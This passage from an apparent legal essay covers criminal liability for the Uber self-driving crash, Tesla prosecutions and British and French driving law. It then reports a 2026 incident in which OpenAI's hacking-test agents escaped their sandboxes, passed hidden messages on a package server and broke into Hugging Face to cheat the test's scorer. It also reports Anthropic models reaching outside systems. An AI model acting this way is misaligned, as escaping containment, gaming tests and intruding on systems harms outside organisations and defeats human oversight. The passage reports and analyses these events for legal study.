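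After the one-second delay, the software braked hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe. In Tempe, the alert came 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Uber had set it to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not rank conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but a British laboratory got similar results in a track test with the same model of car and a dummy pushing a bicycle.

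When Uber resumed testing nine months after the crash, it left Volvo's automatic braking on. Uber had changed the frequency of its own radars and agreed with Volvo which system's commands should take priority. The conflict between the two systems was therefore real but could be solved, which matters in judging whether the risk of testing without Volvo's braking was justified.

### What Uber knew about its drivers

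Without automatic emergency braking, Herzberg's safety depended on Vasquez. Phone records show that Vasquez's account was streaming a television show throughout the journey. Video from inside the car shows that she was looking down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving, and that she looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. Her lawyers said that the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat, and that she was looking down to read a messaging program for Uber employees on a work phone on her knee.

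Uber had a camera facing the driver in every test car, but managers rarely watched the recordings unless someone reported a problem. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 safety drivers breaking the ban on phones. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the others. Midway through this period, it stopped putting a second employee in each car, which allowed it to run more cars. Uber had never disciplined Vasquez and had given her a performance award.

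A few days before the crash, a manager named Robbie Miller emailed a safety warning to the head of the self-driving division, along with other executives and lawyers. According to Fortune (2018), Miller wrote that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage". According to a second Fortune article (2018), he usually blamed either the technology or "poor behavior of the operator", and wrote that a car had been damaged nearly every other day in February.

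The email is weaker evidence than it first appears. The NTSB counted 37 crashes and other incidents in autonomous mode over about 18 months, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit Uber's. None of these incidents resembled a near miss with a pedestrian. Still, by March 2018 Uber knew that some of its drivers were not watching the road, that people crossed roads in unexpected places, and that nothing but the driver would make the car brake hard in time.

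### Why prosecutors charged only the driver

The prosecutor in Maricopa County had worked with Uber, so the decision went to Sheila Polk, the county attorney of neighbouring Yavapai County. In a one-page letter, Polk (2019) found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". She did not explain why, as the law firm Jones Day (2019) noted. She returned the case to Maricopa County. Because the video probably did not show the scene accurately, she recommended an expert analysis of what Vasquez could have seen from the driver's seat, which would not provide evidence about the brakes.

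Polk wrote her letter eight months before the NTSB adopted its report. Her conclusion looks too broad given the facts in that report, though a conviction would have been far from certain. Attribution would have been easier than in Boeing's case because the warnings had reached the head of the division. A jury could also have found that a careful company would have kept a second employee in the car, since Uber had done so until a few months earlier.

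Causation would have been harder to prove. The NTSB, which does not assign legal blame, named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, Herzberg's decision to cross there and Arizona's weak oversight of testing as contributing factors. The Volvo's brakes avoided the collision in 17 of 20 simulations, or 85 per cent, which is lower than the 90 per cent chance of survival that failed to satisfy the English court in *Broughton*. A prosecutor could answer that the other three simulations also supported the prosecution, because the car hit her at less than 10 mph and people usually survive that.

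In 2020 prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. Bryant Walker Smith, a lawyer and engineer who specialises in automated driving, told Streetsblog California (2020) that the charge did "not vindicate Uber in any way". In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame because having only one employee in the car had made a fatal crash inevitable. The prosecutor replied that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road.

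Endangerment in Arizona requires recklessness, whereas the original charge required only criminal negligence. An endangerment charge might still have suited Uber, since it would have avoided the argument over whether Vasquez or the brakes had caused the crash. But it would have been difficult to show that Uber's managers, in an office, were aware of a substantial risk of imminent death or injury.

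### Prosecutions of Tesla drivers

Kevin George Aziz Riad was an ordinary motorist, not an employee testing an experimental system as Vasquez was. He was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance feature, which controls steering and speed but requires the driver to supervise it. In December 2019 his Tesla left a freeway in California, ran a red light and hit a Honda Civic at 74 mph, killing both people inside, as InsideEVs reported. Los Angeles prosecutors charged him with two counts of vehicular manslaughter. NYU Law's *In a Q&A, Mark Geistfeld examines the first criminal prosecution* describes the case as the first American felony prosecution over a fatal crash involving a driver-assistance system. Riad first pleaded not guilty, then pleaded no contest and received probation.

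According to Teslarati, the charging documents did not mention Autopilot. They did not legally need to, because Riad was the driver and using Autopilot no more excused him than using cruise control would have. Fortune (2022) suggested that the charges could serve as a warning to other drivers that they cannot rely on such systems to control their cars.

A more recent case shows how difficult it can be to establish whether the driver or the software was in control. On 19 June 2026 Michael David Butler's Tesla hit a house in Katy, Texas, at 73 mph and killed Martha Avila, aged 76. According to Reuters' *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter over crash into Texas home* (2026), Butler told police that the car was in its Full Self-Driving mode and that he had passed out after changing the music. A Tesla executive said that Butler had overridden the software by flooring the accelerator. Prosecutors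 charged Butler with manslaughter. If Tesla is right, the software had little to do with the death, but the company benefits from that conclusion and designed the system that recorded the evidence.

As of 2026, prosecutors do not seem to have charged any maker of automated vehicles over a death. The closest case involves Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that ran robotaxis. In October 2023 another driver's car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and she landed under a Cruise vehicle, which then dragged her 20 feet to the kerb. She survived. According to Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026), California regulators fined Cruise after concluding that it had not been fully truthful about what happened. In November 2024 Cruise also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report about the incident, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine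 to avoid a trial. As with Boeing's fraud charge, the alleged crime was misleading a regulator rather than causing harm.

### Why blame settles on the nearest person

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in Vasquez's position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The person takes the blame for the failure of a system they had limited control over.

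Ordinary legal reasoning encourages blaming the driver rather than the company. Traffic law gives the driver a clear duty, and her failure comes last in the sequence of events. The evidence against her may be a few seconds of video, while the evidence against the company is spread across many engineering and staffing decisions made by different people over several years. A company can also deliberately put someone in that position. Uber had made the driver responsible for every emergency, so any serious software mistake she did not correct was also her mistake.

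People are bad at supervising machines that rarely fail. The NTSB calls this automation complacency, and cites studies in which people were worse at noticing the failures of more reliable systems. A company that improves its software may therefore make its safety drivers less attentive. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the Arizona State Law Journal, questions whether it is reasonable to expect Vasquez or anyone else to respond instantly when the software fails.

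That is a good objection to blaming a driver whose attention has drifted. It is a weaker defence of Vasquez, who, according to the NTSB, was watching television and would otherwise have had enough time to react. It is probably strongest as an argument against Uber, which could have foreseen that some drivers would stop paying attention and had already caught 18 drivers using their phones.

### Should programmers be liable?

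Marta Bo, in *Are Programmers in or out of Control?*, considers the Uber case typical of a tendency to hold users responsible and overlook developers. Bo would link a programmer's conduct to the harm only if the programmer could understand and foresee the risk and controlling it was part of their job. A badly designed algorithm for recognising objects or predicting their movements could meet both conditions. Uber's software is a good example, since its purpose included predicting where people would go, and Uber knew that some would cross the road away from a crossing.

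Bo is more lenient where the fault lies in the data. Many driving systems learn from hand-labelled images, and if the labels are wrong, Bo thinks the programmer arguably could not foresee the resulting accident. This seems too generous, because any programmer who works with such data knows that it contains errors and can test how they affect the system. But Bo acknowledges that "programmer" is a simplification, because data labellers, component makers and many others contribute to a car's behaviour.

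Giannini and Kwik (2023), in *Negligence Failures and Negligence Fixes*, use the term "negligence failure" for a case in which an AI system causes harm but nobody can be blamed under the usual tests of awareness, foreseeability and risk-taking. One difficulty is how specific the foresight has to be, since everyone who makes or drives a car knows in general terms that it may kill somebody. Giannini and Kwik also reject requiring constant human supervision, because this ignores the limits of human attention and often removes the benefit of automation.

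Sabine Gless, Emily Silverman and Thomas Weigend proposed a compromise in a 2016 article, *If Robots Cause Harm, Who Is to Blame?* They accept that someone who lets a self-teaching robot interact with people can foresee that it may get out of control, and that this alone could support a charge of negligence. But they would limit liability to people who fail to take reasonable measures to control the risk, because robots also bring large benefits.

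One advantage of this compromise is that the jury does not have to decide whether anyone could have predicted a particular misclassification. In Uber's case, the jury would ask why Volvo's automatic emergency braking was off and why only one person was in the car. Uber has described the change to one driver as an operational decision. If these were the worst failures, prosecutors should consider charging the managers or the company rather than the programmer who wrote the classification code.

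### The Automated Vehicles Act 2024

Britain has tried to decide in advance who is responsible. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a car as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it in order to intervene. For each authorised car, a company called the "authorised self-driving entity" must ensure that the car keeps meeting this standard.

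The person in the driving seat becomes the "user-in-charge". While the self-driving feature is on, this person is generally not criminally liable for how the car drives. If the car goes through a red light and kills someone, prosecutors cannot charge the user-in-charge with causing death by dangerous driving. The user-in-charge remains responsible for other matters, such as insurance. They must also take over if the car gives a proper warning that it needs a driver, and they lose the immunity if they have had enough time to respond and have not done so. Before Parliament passed the Act, Giannini and Kwik recommended testing such warnings on real people to make sure they could take control in the time allowed. For a car with no user-in-charge, such as a robotaxi, a licensed operator must oversee the journey.

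The Act would not have protected Vasquez or Riad. Uber's test car and Tesla's Autopilot both needed someone to watch the road, so neither would have counted as self-driving. The immunity prevents the unfair blaming of people who were entitled to look away. It does not help people who must supervise an unreliable machine, and they are the ones prosecutors have charged so far.

If an authorised car breaks a traffic rule, the company does not simply take on the driver's criminal liability, but regulators can fine it, order it to correct the fault, or suspend the car's authorisation. The main crimes for companies are giving the government false or misleading information about the safety of their vehicles and withholding safety information that they had to provide. If the concealed danger kills or seriously injures someone, the company commits a more serious offence with a longer maximum sentence.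 The company has a due diligence defence, and individual managers can also be guilty. A separate offence covers marketing that is likely to make drivers think a car can drive itself when it cannot.

As with the fraud charge against Boeing, prosecutors can prove these offences without showing that anyone foresaw a death. A company knows whether it has told the regulator about the misclassifications it has already seen, even if it cannot predict when its software will next misclassify a pedestrian.

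An offence of withholding information applies only where there is a duty to provide it. When Uber began testing in Arizona, the state did not require an application, so there was no safety case in which Uber could have lied. The NTSB later recommended requiring companies to submit one. A company that has not looked for a danger has no knowledge of it to conceal, so such offences work only if regulators also require thorough tests. Where a company has been honest but grossly careless, prosecutors would still have to rely on the general law, including corporate manslaughter.

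### France

French law also protects the driver while an automated system is in control, provided that the driver uses it as instructed and takes over when prompted. It differs in that the manufacturer can be guilty of the ordinary offences of unintentional homicide or injury if the car kills or injures someone during that time and the prosecution proves that the manufacturer was at fault.

France therefore prosecutes the manufacturer for the death itself, whereas the new British offences punish it for hiding the danger. The French rule covers a company that has told the regulator everything and still designed its software carelessly. It also asks for less fault than English manslaughter, because under the French penal code a company can be guilty through simple negligence. But the prosecution still has to find the careless decision and connect it to the death, so a French court trying a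 case like Herzberg's would face much the same arguments about the brakes and the driver. (Giannini and Kwik compare both countries with Singapore, whose proposals cover AI systems in general.)

The French rules have applied since September 2022, but in June 2025 Britain's Department for Transport announced that it would not implement the Act in full until the second half of 2027, though small pilots of driverless taxis and buses could begin in spring 2026. On that timetable, a British prosecutor dealing with a death in late 2026 might be unable to use the new scheme and have to rely on dangerous driving, gross negligence manslaughter and corporate manslaughter.

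## OpenAI's agents and the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody had told the agents to do this. OpenAI was both the developer and the operator, and the model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that it never intended to release. After Uber's self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg, prosecutors could charge the driver who should have been watching the road. Nobody was assigned to watch any one of OpenAI's agents, so prosecutors would have to charge the company or the people who decided to run the test.

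### The test and the attack

The agents were taking ExploitGym, an evaluation of 898 hacking tasks. Each task gives an agent a program with a specified flaw, which it must exploit to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof that it has broken in. To find out the most its models could do, OpenAI left out the filters that block dangerous hacking requests in its commercial products and, as OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July, made the models less inclined to refuse such requests.

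OpenAI relied on containment for safety. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct internet connection. But agents sometimes need to install software, so OpenAI let them use an internal server that was connected to the internet and fetched software packages from it.

Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's technical report on the incident says that none of its models had ever solved 198 of them. OpenAI had trained the research model to be highly persistent, and agents that could not pass honestly kept looking for other ways to pass. Researchers from two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, later studied the agents' messages and written reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found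 a way to leave messages on the package server. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI has confirmed the figure of 700.

The agents reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in the package server. They found Hugging Face login credentials publicly visible online and used them together with flaws in Hugging Face's systems. From 11 to 13 July they ran commands on dozens of its servers, gained administrator-level access to parts of its network and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal, and stored files in a stranger's account on another service.

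The agents did all this to cheat on the test. They had worked out within hours how to produce the flags without doing the tasks, but they believed that the automatic scorer would check how they had obtained them. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack did not raise their scores. Some agents recognised that they were going beyond their task, and one wrote "This is arguably unauthorized" in its reasoning.

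Most of what the public knows about OpenAI's conduct comes from OpenAI. The outside investigators spent six days on its premises, and their agreement covered the agents' behaviour but not the safeguards or the company's response. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, although they say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. A prosecutor who could compel staff to testify might learn more about who knew what.

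### What OpenAI's staff saw

The attack followed two months of warning signs. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff saw or did |
|---|---|---|
| 8 to 13 May | Tried to reach the internet during training, and left each other notes on the package server | Apparently noticed nothing |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the server; other agents used strangers' credentials on Hugging Face | Around this date, one team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
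| 26 and 27 June | Took administrator control of the server and scanned the internal network | On-call staff traced an alert to ExploitGym and advised that the test need not stop |
| 4 to 6 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | Responders discovered the break-in, rebuilt the server and blocked the routes they knew of |
| 7 July | | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests |
| 8 to 13 July | Reached the internet again and attacked Hugging Face | Apparently noticed nothing |
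| 19 and 20 July | Broke into OpenAI's own research systems | An alert led staff to stop the test, and they then connected the agents to Hugging Face |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that by 27 June responders had traced the activity to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network, so they knew that the agents were not staying in their sandboxes. Eight days later, other responders found that agents had taken over the entire server. OpenAI restarted the tests two days after that, and the agents were back on the internet within about 24 hours.

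Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack, but that the company did not know which model was responsible. Hugging Face had counted more than 17,000 recorded events and reported the incident to law enforcement. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether its data was affected. OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion only on 20 July, when its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored.

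In its first public statement, OpenAI said its security team had discovered the activity internally. The team did discover the break-in to OpenAI's own systems, but OpenAI seems not to have known about the attack on another company until that company announced it, as Forlini (2026) also concluded in *OpenAI agents passed secret notes for months*. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of agents' written reasoning, and says the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

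### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The main American federal law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Its offences are in govinfo's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure § 1030*, and four of them could plausibly apply:

| Subsection | Mental state required | Result required | Longest prison term for a first offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a)(2)(C) | Intentional access without authorisation | The defendant obtains information | 1 year, or 5 in aggravated cases |
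| (a)(5)(A) | Knowingly sending a program or command, and intending damage | Damage | Usually 10 years |
| (a)(5)(B) | Intentional access without authorisation, and recklessness about damage | Damage | 5 years |
| (a)(5)(C) | Intentional access without authorisation | Damage and loss | 1 year |

The ten-year and five-year maximums for damage apply only if the offence causes one of several listed harms, such as losses of at least $5,000 in a year or damage to ten or more computers. Otherwise, the maximum is one year. The maximum under (a)(5)(A) is higher if someone is seriously injured or killed.

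A prosecutor could prove most of the physical elements without much trouble. The Act protects any computer used in interstate or foreign commerce, which includes Hugging Face's servers. The agents had no permission to access those servers and obtained private code and data from them. "Loss" includes the reasonable cost of responding to an attack, and Hugging Face brought in outside forensic specialists, so its losses presumably passed the $5,000 threshold.

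Damage is a little less certain. The Act defines it as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. A court could well find that the agents caused damage, because they installed a program for controlling Hugging Face's servers remotely and altered a private code repository, and Hugging Face had to rebuild the machines they had compromised. But Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models, and copying a file does not obviously impair it.

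The difficulty is that every offence in the table requires intentional access, except (a)(5)(A), which requires intentional damage instead. Subsection (a)(5)(B) covers reckless damage, but only if the defendant intentionally accessed a computer without permission. A rule of this form would cover a burglar who knocks over a lamp in the dark, but not a man whose loose dog gets into a neighbour's house and breaks one, however reckless he was, because he never meant anything to enter.

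The law firm Ballard Spahr has made the best-known argument for charging OpenAI under this subsection. In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) suggest that a company may recklessly disregard a known risk if it tells a highly capable model to exploit software, deliberately disables its safeguards and leaves it some route to the internet. This is a reasonable argument about recklessness, but it doesn't establish intentional access, which the subsection requires first. They cite a civil case in which Porsche caused unintended damage by sending a software update to a customer's car, but Porsche meant the update to reach the car, whereas OpenAI did not mean its agents to reach Hugging Face.

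### Morris and his worm

The nearest precedent is the prosecution of Robert Tappan Morris, who also lost control of a program. In 1988 Morris, a first-year doctoral student at Cornell, wrote a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer, to expose weaknesses in network security. To keep it harmless, he designed it to use little computing time and to ask each computer whether it already had a copy, so that copies would not pile up. But he worried that programmers would block the worm by making their computers falsely answer yes, so he had it copy itself anyway every seventh time it received that answer.

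Morris had badly underestimated how often the worm would query computers. Computers crashed at universities, military sites and medical research centres, and each site spent from $200 to more than $53,000 dealing with the worm. Morris and a friend sent out instructions for killing it, but the network was so clogged that they arrived too late.

The jury convicted Morris under an earlier version of the Act, which punished anyone who intentionally accessed certain computers without authorisation and thereby caused a loss of $1,000 or more. He received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. Morris argued on appeal that the prosecution also had to prove that he intended the loss. The Second Circuit, a federal appeal court, disagreed in *United States v. Morris* (1991), because the previous statute had required a mental state for both the access and the damage,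 and Congress had kept that requirement only for the access. Another federal appeal court rejected the argument that the defendant had to intend damage in *Sablan* (1996), as Kerr notes in an article on unauthorised access.

A prosecutor could cite *Morris* to argue that OpenAI does not escape liability merely because its agents did more harm than it wanted or acted without further instructions. But Morris designed his worm to enter computers on which he had no account, partly by guessing passwords. Only the scale of the result was an accident, whereas OpenAI did not intend the intrusion at all.

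The judgment also explains why Congress chose the word "intentionally" in 1986. A Senate committee wanted to exclude "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless" access and focus on people who clearly meant to get into someone else's files. A company that runs an insecure test seems to be on the careless side of that line, even if it is very careless.

### Whether the agents' access was OpenAI's

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published reports would make them read like an indictment with a confession attached. He is probably right. If a human tester had broken into Hugging Face to pass an assigned test, OpenAI could be guilty under *respondeat superior*, even if it had forbidden the break-in. The tester's note that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" would be strong evidence of intent.

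However, that rule covers only employees, and an AI agent is not one, so the substitution changes the legal position. The Act's definition of a "person" covers individuals, firms and government bodies and ends with "legal or other entity", but a judge would probably read that last phrase as meaning other kinds of organisation. No court has yet ruled on how to assess intent when an AI system carries out the intrusion, and criminal courts are usually reluctant to extend a statute to a new kind of defendant without new legislation.

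A prosecutor could instead treat the agents as tools and attribute the access to OpenAI, just as someone who programs a machine to pick a lock has himself broken in. The agents' own reasoning would then not matter, but the prosecutor would have to show that a human being had the required intention. OpenAI's staff intended the agents to break into practice targets that the company had set up, which was lawful. The rule that a man who shoots at one person and kills another is still a murderer would not help the prosecutor either, because that man set out to commit a crime.

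*The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026), an article on the news site CyberScoop, collects lawyers' views on these questions. Leonard Bailey, who used to head the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, says in the article that he would not rely on the Act as it stands. The department's policy requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have known of any access to Hugging Face until it was over.

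Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at the firm Rimon, by contrast, thinks only the first company to have such an incident can say it did not know its agents could do this, and that a later company would be acting at least knowingly. But knowing that something can happen is different from knowing that it will. Congress also replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in the relevant offences to make them harder to prove. Kajunju's argument is better suited to recklessness, for which awareness of a risk is enough.

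The argument would be much stronger if staff had found the agents inside Hugging Face on 12 July and let them carry on for the sake of the results, because that would look like a decision to use the access. Avoiding the agents' logs in order not to find out might be wilful blindness, but OpenAI's failure to read them seems to have been an oversight.

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI to access or damage computers illegally. The order may make prosecutors keener to bring such cases, but it cannot remove any element of an offence that they must prove.

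### The Computer Misuse Act 1990

Suppose a British developer had run the same test and its agents had broken into a British company. Under section 1 of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, a person commits an offence if he causes a computer to perform any function with intent to secure access to a program or data, knowing that the access he intends is unauthorised.

This wording avoids some of the argument about whose access it was. The developer caused its own computers to perform a function when it started the test, and it intended the agents to get into programs. It would not matter that nobody had a particular program in mind. But the staff intended the agents to access only the practice targets, and they had authorised that access. The charge would therefore fail for the same reason as in America.

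Two other offences in the *Computer Misuse Act 1990* can be committed recklessly. Section 3 covers a person who intends to impair the operation of a computer or is reckless about doing so. Section 3ZA deals with serious damage and is partly an endangerment offence, because it applies even if an act only creates a significant risk of such damage. But both sections require the defendant to do an unauthorised act in relation to a computer and know that it is unauthorised, and starting a test on one's own computers does not meet that requirement.

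The new British rule that makes a company guilty of its senior managers' offences would not help either, because no senior manager would have committed one. The ordinary English offence of criminal damage covers recklessness, but altering a computer's contents counts as damage only if it impairs the computer's physical condition.

Mishcon de Reya, a London law firm, reaches much the same conclusion about section 1 in its commentary *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026). It asks whether Parliament should make it an offence to negligently or recklessly release a system that can cause real harm to other people's computers. The gap is understandable, since in 1990 a program that broke into a computer nearly always did so because somebody wanted it to, and requiring intent therefore let few guilty people escape conviction.

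### Was it reckless?

OpenAI seems most open to blame for restarting the tests on 7 July, but neither Act covers that decision. Legislators have begun to propose new offences for AI developers, for example in the AI Agent Accountability Act. If a statute made it a crime to recklessly let an AI agent break into someone else's computer, and used the Model Penal Code's ordinary definition of recklessness, the prosecution would have to prove each part of that definition to convict OpenAI for the restart.

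The risk was surely substantial by 7 July. The agents had already got onto the internet once and taken control of a server. They were good at hacking, because that was what the test measured, and OpenAI had switched off the filters that would normally have stopped them. OpenAI also says that looking for forbidden shortcuts is a long-standing problem in all the leading models. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that by late July METR had documented dozens of other incidents of agents misbehaving at the major AI companies. This does not prove that anyone at OpenAI had those incidents in mind.

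OpenAI has a good justification for running hacking tests without filters. It has to know how dangerous a model is before it can decide what safeguards the model needs, and a test with the filters on would measure the filters as well as the model. But this does not justify leaving a connection to the internet that agents had already abused, or restarting after two days. The only obvious drawback of waiting was slower research, and after the attack OpenAI accepted strict controls "at the cost of research velocity".

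Awareness would be the hardest element to prove. OpenAI says that the leaders who dealt with the incident of 5 July did not know of the message board or understand its significance. The team that had seen forbidden internet access in late May might not have known about the break-in to the server. The on-call staff of 27 June knew that agents were moving through the internal network, but they might have seen this as a risk only to OpenAI's own computers.

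If all that is true, perhaps no single person was aware of the whole risk to outsiders. OpenAI would then be in the same position as the AI company in the hospital example, and a recklessness charge would depend on whether the court would extend *Bank of New England* to conscious disregard of a risk. The most important evidence would be what the person who approved the restart had read or heard about the events of May and June.

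OpenAI could also point to its precautions. It had sandboxes, restrictions on network access and a monitoring tool that raised the alarm on 27 June. When the server failed in July, staff took it offline within a day, replaced it, removed the credentials that the agents had misused and told the manufacturer about the flaw. The agents then escaped through a different flaw that nobody knew about. This response suggests that the company cared what its agents did, and a jury might think that it honestly tried to fix the problem and overestimated how well the repair had worked.

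The reply about the unknown flaw is weaker than it sounds, because the agents had already found one unknown flaw in the same server in June, so it was hardly surprising that they found another. (Whether a developer must foresee the particular route to the harm is part of the wider question of unpredictability.) OpenAI's monitoring can also be criticised. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, told Forlini that reading agents' logs "sounds like 101 of agent monitoring". OpenAI was already monitoring the reasoning of the agents its staff used for coding, but had focused less on research tests. Only afterwards, when it reviewed old training records, did it learn that the model had increasingly been probing its surroundings for weaknesses.

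Failing to look at available evidence suggests criminal negligence more than recklessness. A reasonable company that had just discovered a break-in by its own agents would have asked whether they had done anything similar before, and OpenAI could have found the answer in its own files. Whether failing to ask was a *gross* departure from ordinary care is a matter of judgment. On the published facts, a negligence charge would have a fair chance of success. A recklessness charge would probably fail unless documents show that someone with authority over the restart knew about the earlier escapes.

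However, this imaginary offence concerns break-ins. Nobody was hurt in July, and nothing in the published record suggests that anyone at OpenAI was aware of a risk to life. So the existing offences that cover recklessness or gross negligence, such as manslaughter and reckless endangerment, would not apply. If the agents had got into a hospital's systems instead, the prosecution would need evidence that OpenAI had reason to expect a danger to life.

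### Test environments that were not sealed

Days after OpenAI's first disclosure, Anthropic announced that its Claude models had also broken into other organisations' systems. Cohen and colleagues report that the models did so during hacking tests and reached the production systems of three organisations. Anthropic blamed a "misconfiguration" that had left some of its test environments connected to the internet, although it had told the models that they had no internet access. It found the incidents when OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to review its records. Two of the three organisations had not noticed the intrusions. Meta has also disclosed an incident in which a test environment was not properly sealed.

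OpenAI knew that its sandboxes were connected to the outside through the package server and relied on the server to control that connection, whereas Anthropic believed there was no connection, which was a mistake of fact. In *International Minerals*, the Supreme Court accepted that a shipper who honestly thought he was sending distilled water, when it was acid, would not be guilty. Similarly, a company that honestly thinks its test is sealed is not reckless, because it is not consciously disregarding a risk of escape. Its access is also the kind of "mistaken" or "inadvertent" access that Congress left out of the Act.

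Such a company could still be negligent. Checking whether a test environment is connected to the internet is much easier than predicting what an agent will do there. An engineer can try to open an outside web page from inside the sandbox. If Anthropic did not check this, its omission was in one respect more basic than OpenAI's failure to anticipate an unknown flaw. But as far as is publicly known, Anthropic had not received a series of warnings like those OpenAI received in May and June.

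The instruction may also have affected the models' behaviour, since a model told it is offline could easily treat any computer it reaches as part of the exercise. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, often noted that Hugging Face was outside the test and attacked it anyway. This difference does not affect the companies' liability under current law, because only human mental states count, but it could matter to a jury deciding what each company should have expected. Anthropic's models may have been following the exercise as they understood it, in which case the remedy would be a properly sealed test. OpenAI would also have to ask why its agents continued after recognising that Hugging Face was outside the test.

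The defence of honest mistake will get weaker with each incident. After July 2026, every developer that runs hacking tests has reason to check its containment, and a company that does not will find it harder to claim that it never considered that containment might fail. Lawyers at Mishcon de Reya made this point two days after OpenAI's first statement.

### Lawsuits, subpoenas and inquiries

As of early December 2026, prosecutors do not seem to have charged OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta or any of their employees with a crime over these incidents. Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement before anyone knew whose agents were responsible. Johnson's October article still treated charges as hypothetical.

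California has gone further than any other American state. It sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. The case is civil, so the state does not have to prove its allegations beyond reasonable doubt and nobody can go to prison. Advocacy groups brought another civil suit the same month. Alabama has issued a subpoena, which demands evidence but does not accuse anyone of an offence.

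By mid-October, the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models. It plans to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as December, according to a Reuters account of a Bloomberg report. These are regulatory proceedings under the EU's AI Act, which allows fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Some lawyers argue that the Act exempts research and therefore does not cover internal tests. If they are right, the Act has the same kind of gap as a dangerous-dog law that covers only public places.

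The victims could also sue under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which allows civil claims by people who suffer damage or loss from a violation. But they would have to prove a violation, which again requires intent, and the Act expressly rules out claims for the negligent design of software. A negligence claim under another law looks more promising. Hugging Face has shown little sign of wanting to sue, and Delangue said in OpenAI's July announcement that the company was grateful for the collaboration.

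In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI calls the attack a "warning shot" and accepts that it needs stronger containment and monitoring. It also maintains that the agents' actions were unintended, that the test lacked the protections OpenAI gives its customers, and that the attack did not affect customers' data. It has shut down the research model and restricted access to it, cut the test systems' connections to the outside, and authorised staff who receive the most serious alerts to stop an experiment. OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

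OpenAI's candour carries some legal risk. The technical report is the main public evidence that staff saw agents escaping before July, and California will presumably rely on it to show that the attack was foreseeable. The civil cases could also reveal the internal messages behind the decision to restart. Those messages would also interest a criminal prosecutor investigating a later attack, if a legislature had by then created an offence that fitted the facts.

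## Chatbot makers in Shanghai and Florida

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face although no human had asked them to. Chatbots more often do harm in response to a user's request, either because the answer is itself illegal or because the user commits a crime with it. Chinese courts have sent eight people to prison over illegal answers. Florida's attorney general is investigating OpenAI, which he accuses of facilitating a mass shooting in which the attacker may have used a chatbot's answers.

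### Alien Chat

Alien Chat was a companion app that offered young people intimacy and emotional support from AI characters. Newspapers call its two makers by the pseudonyms Wang and Li, according to The Star's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* (2026). They connected the app to a foreign large language model, which they had not trained, and wrote the system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before it reads a user's messages.

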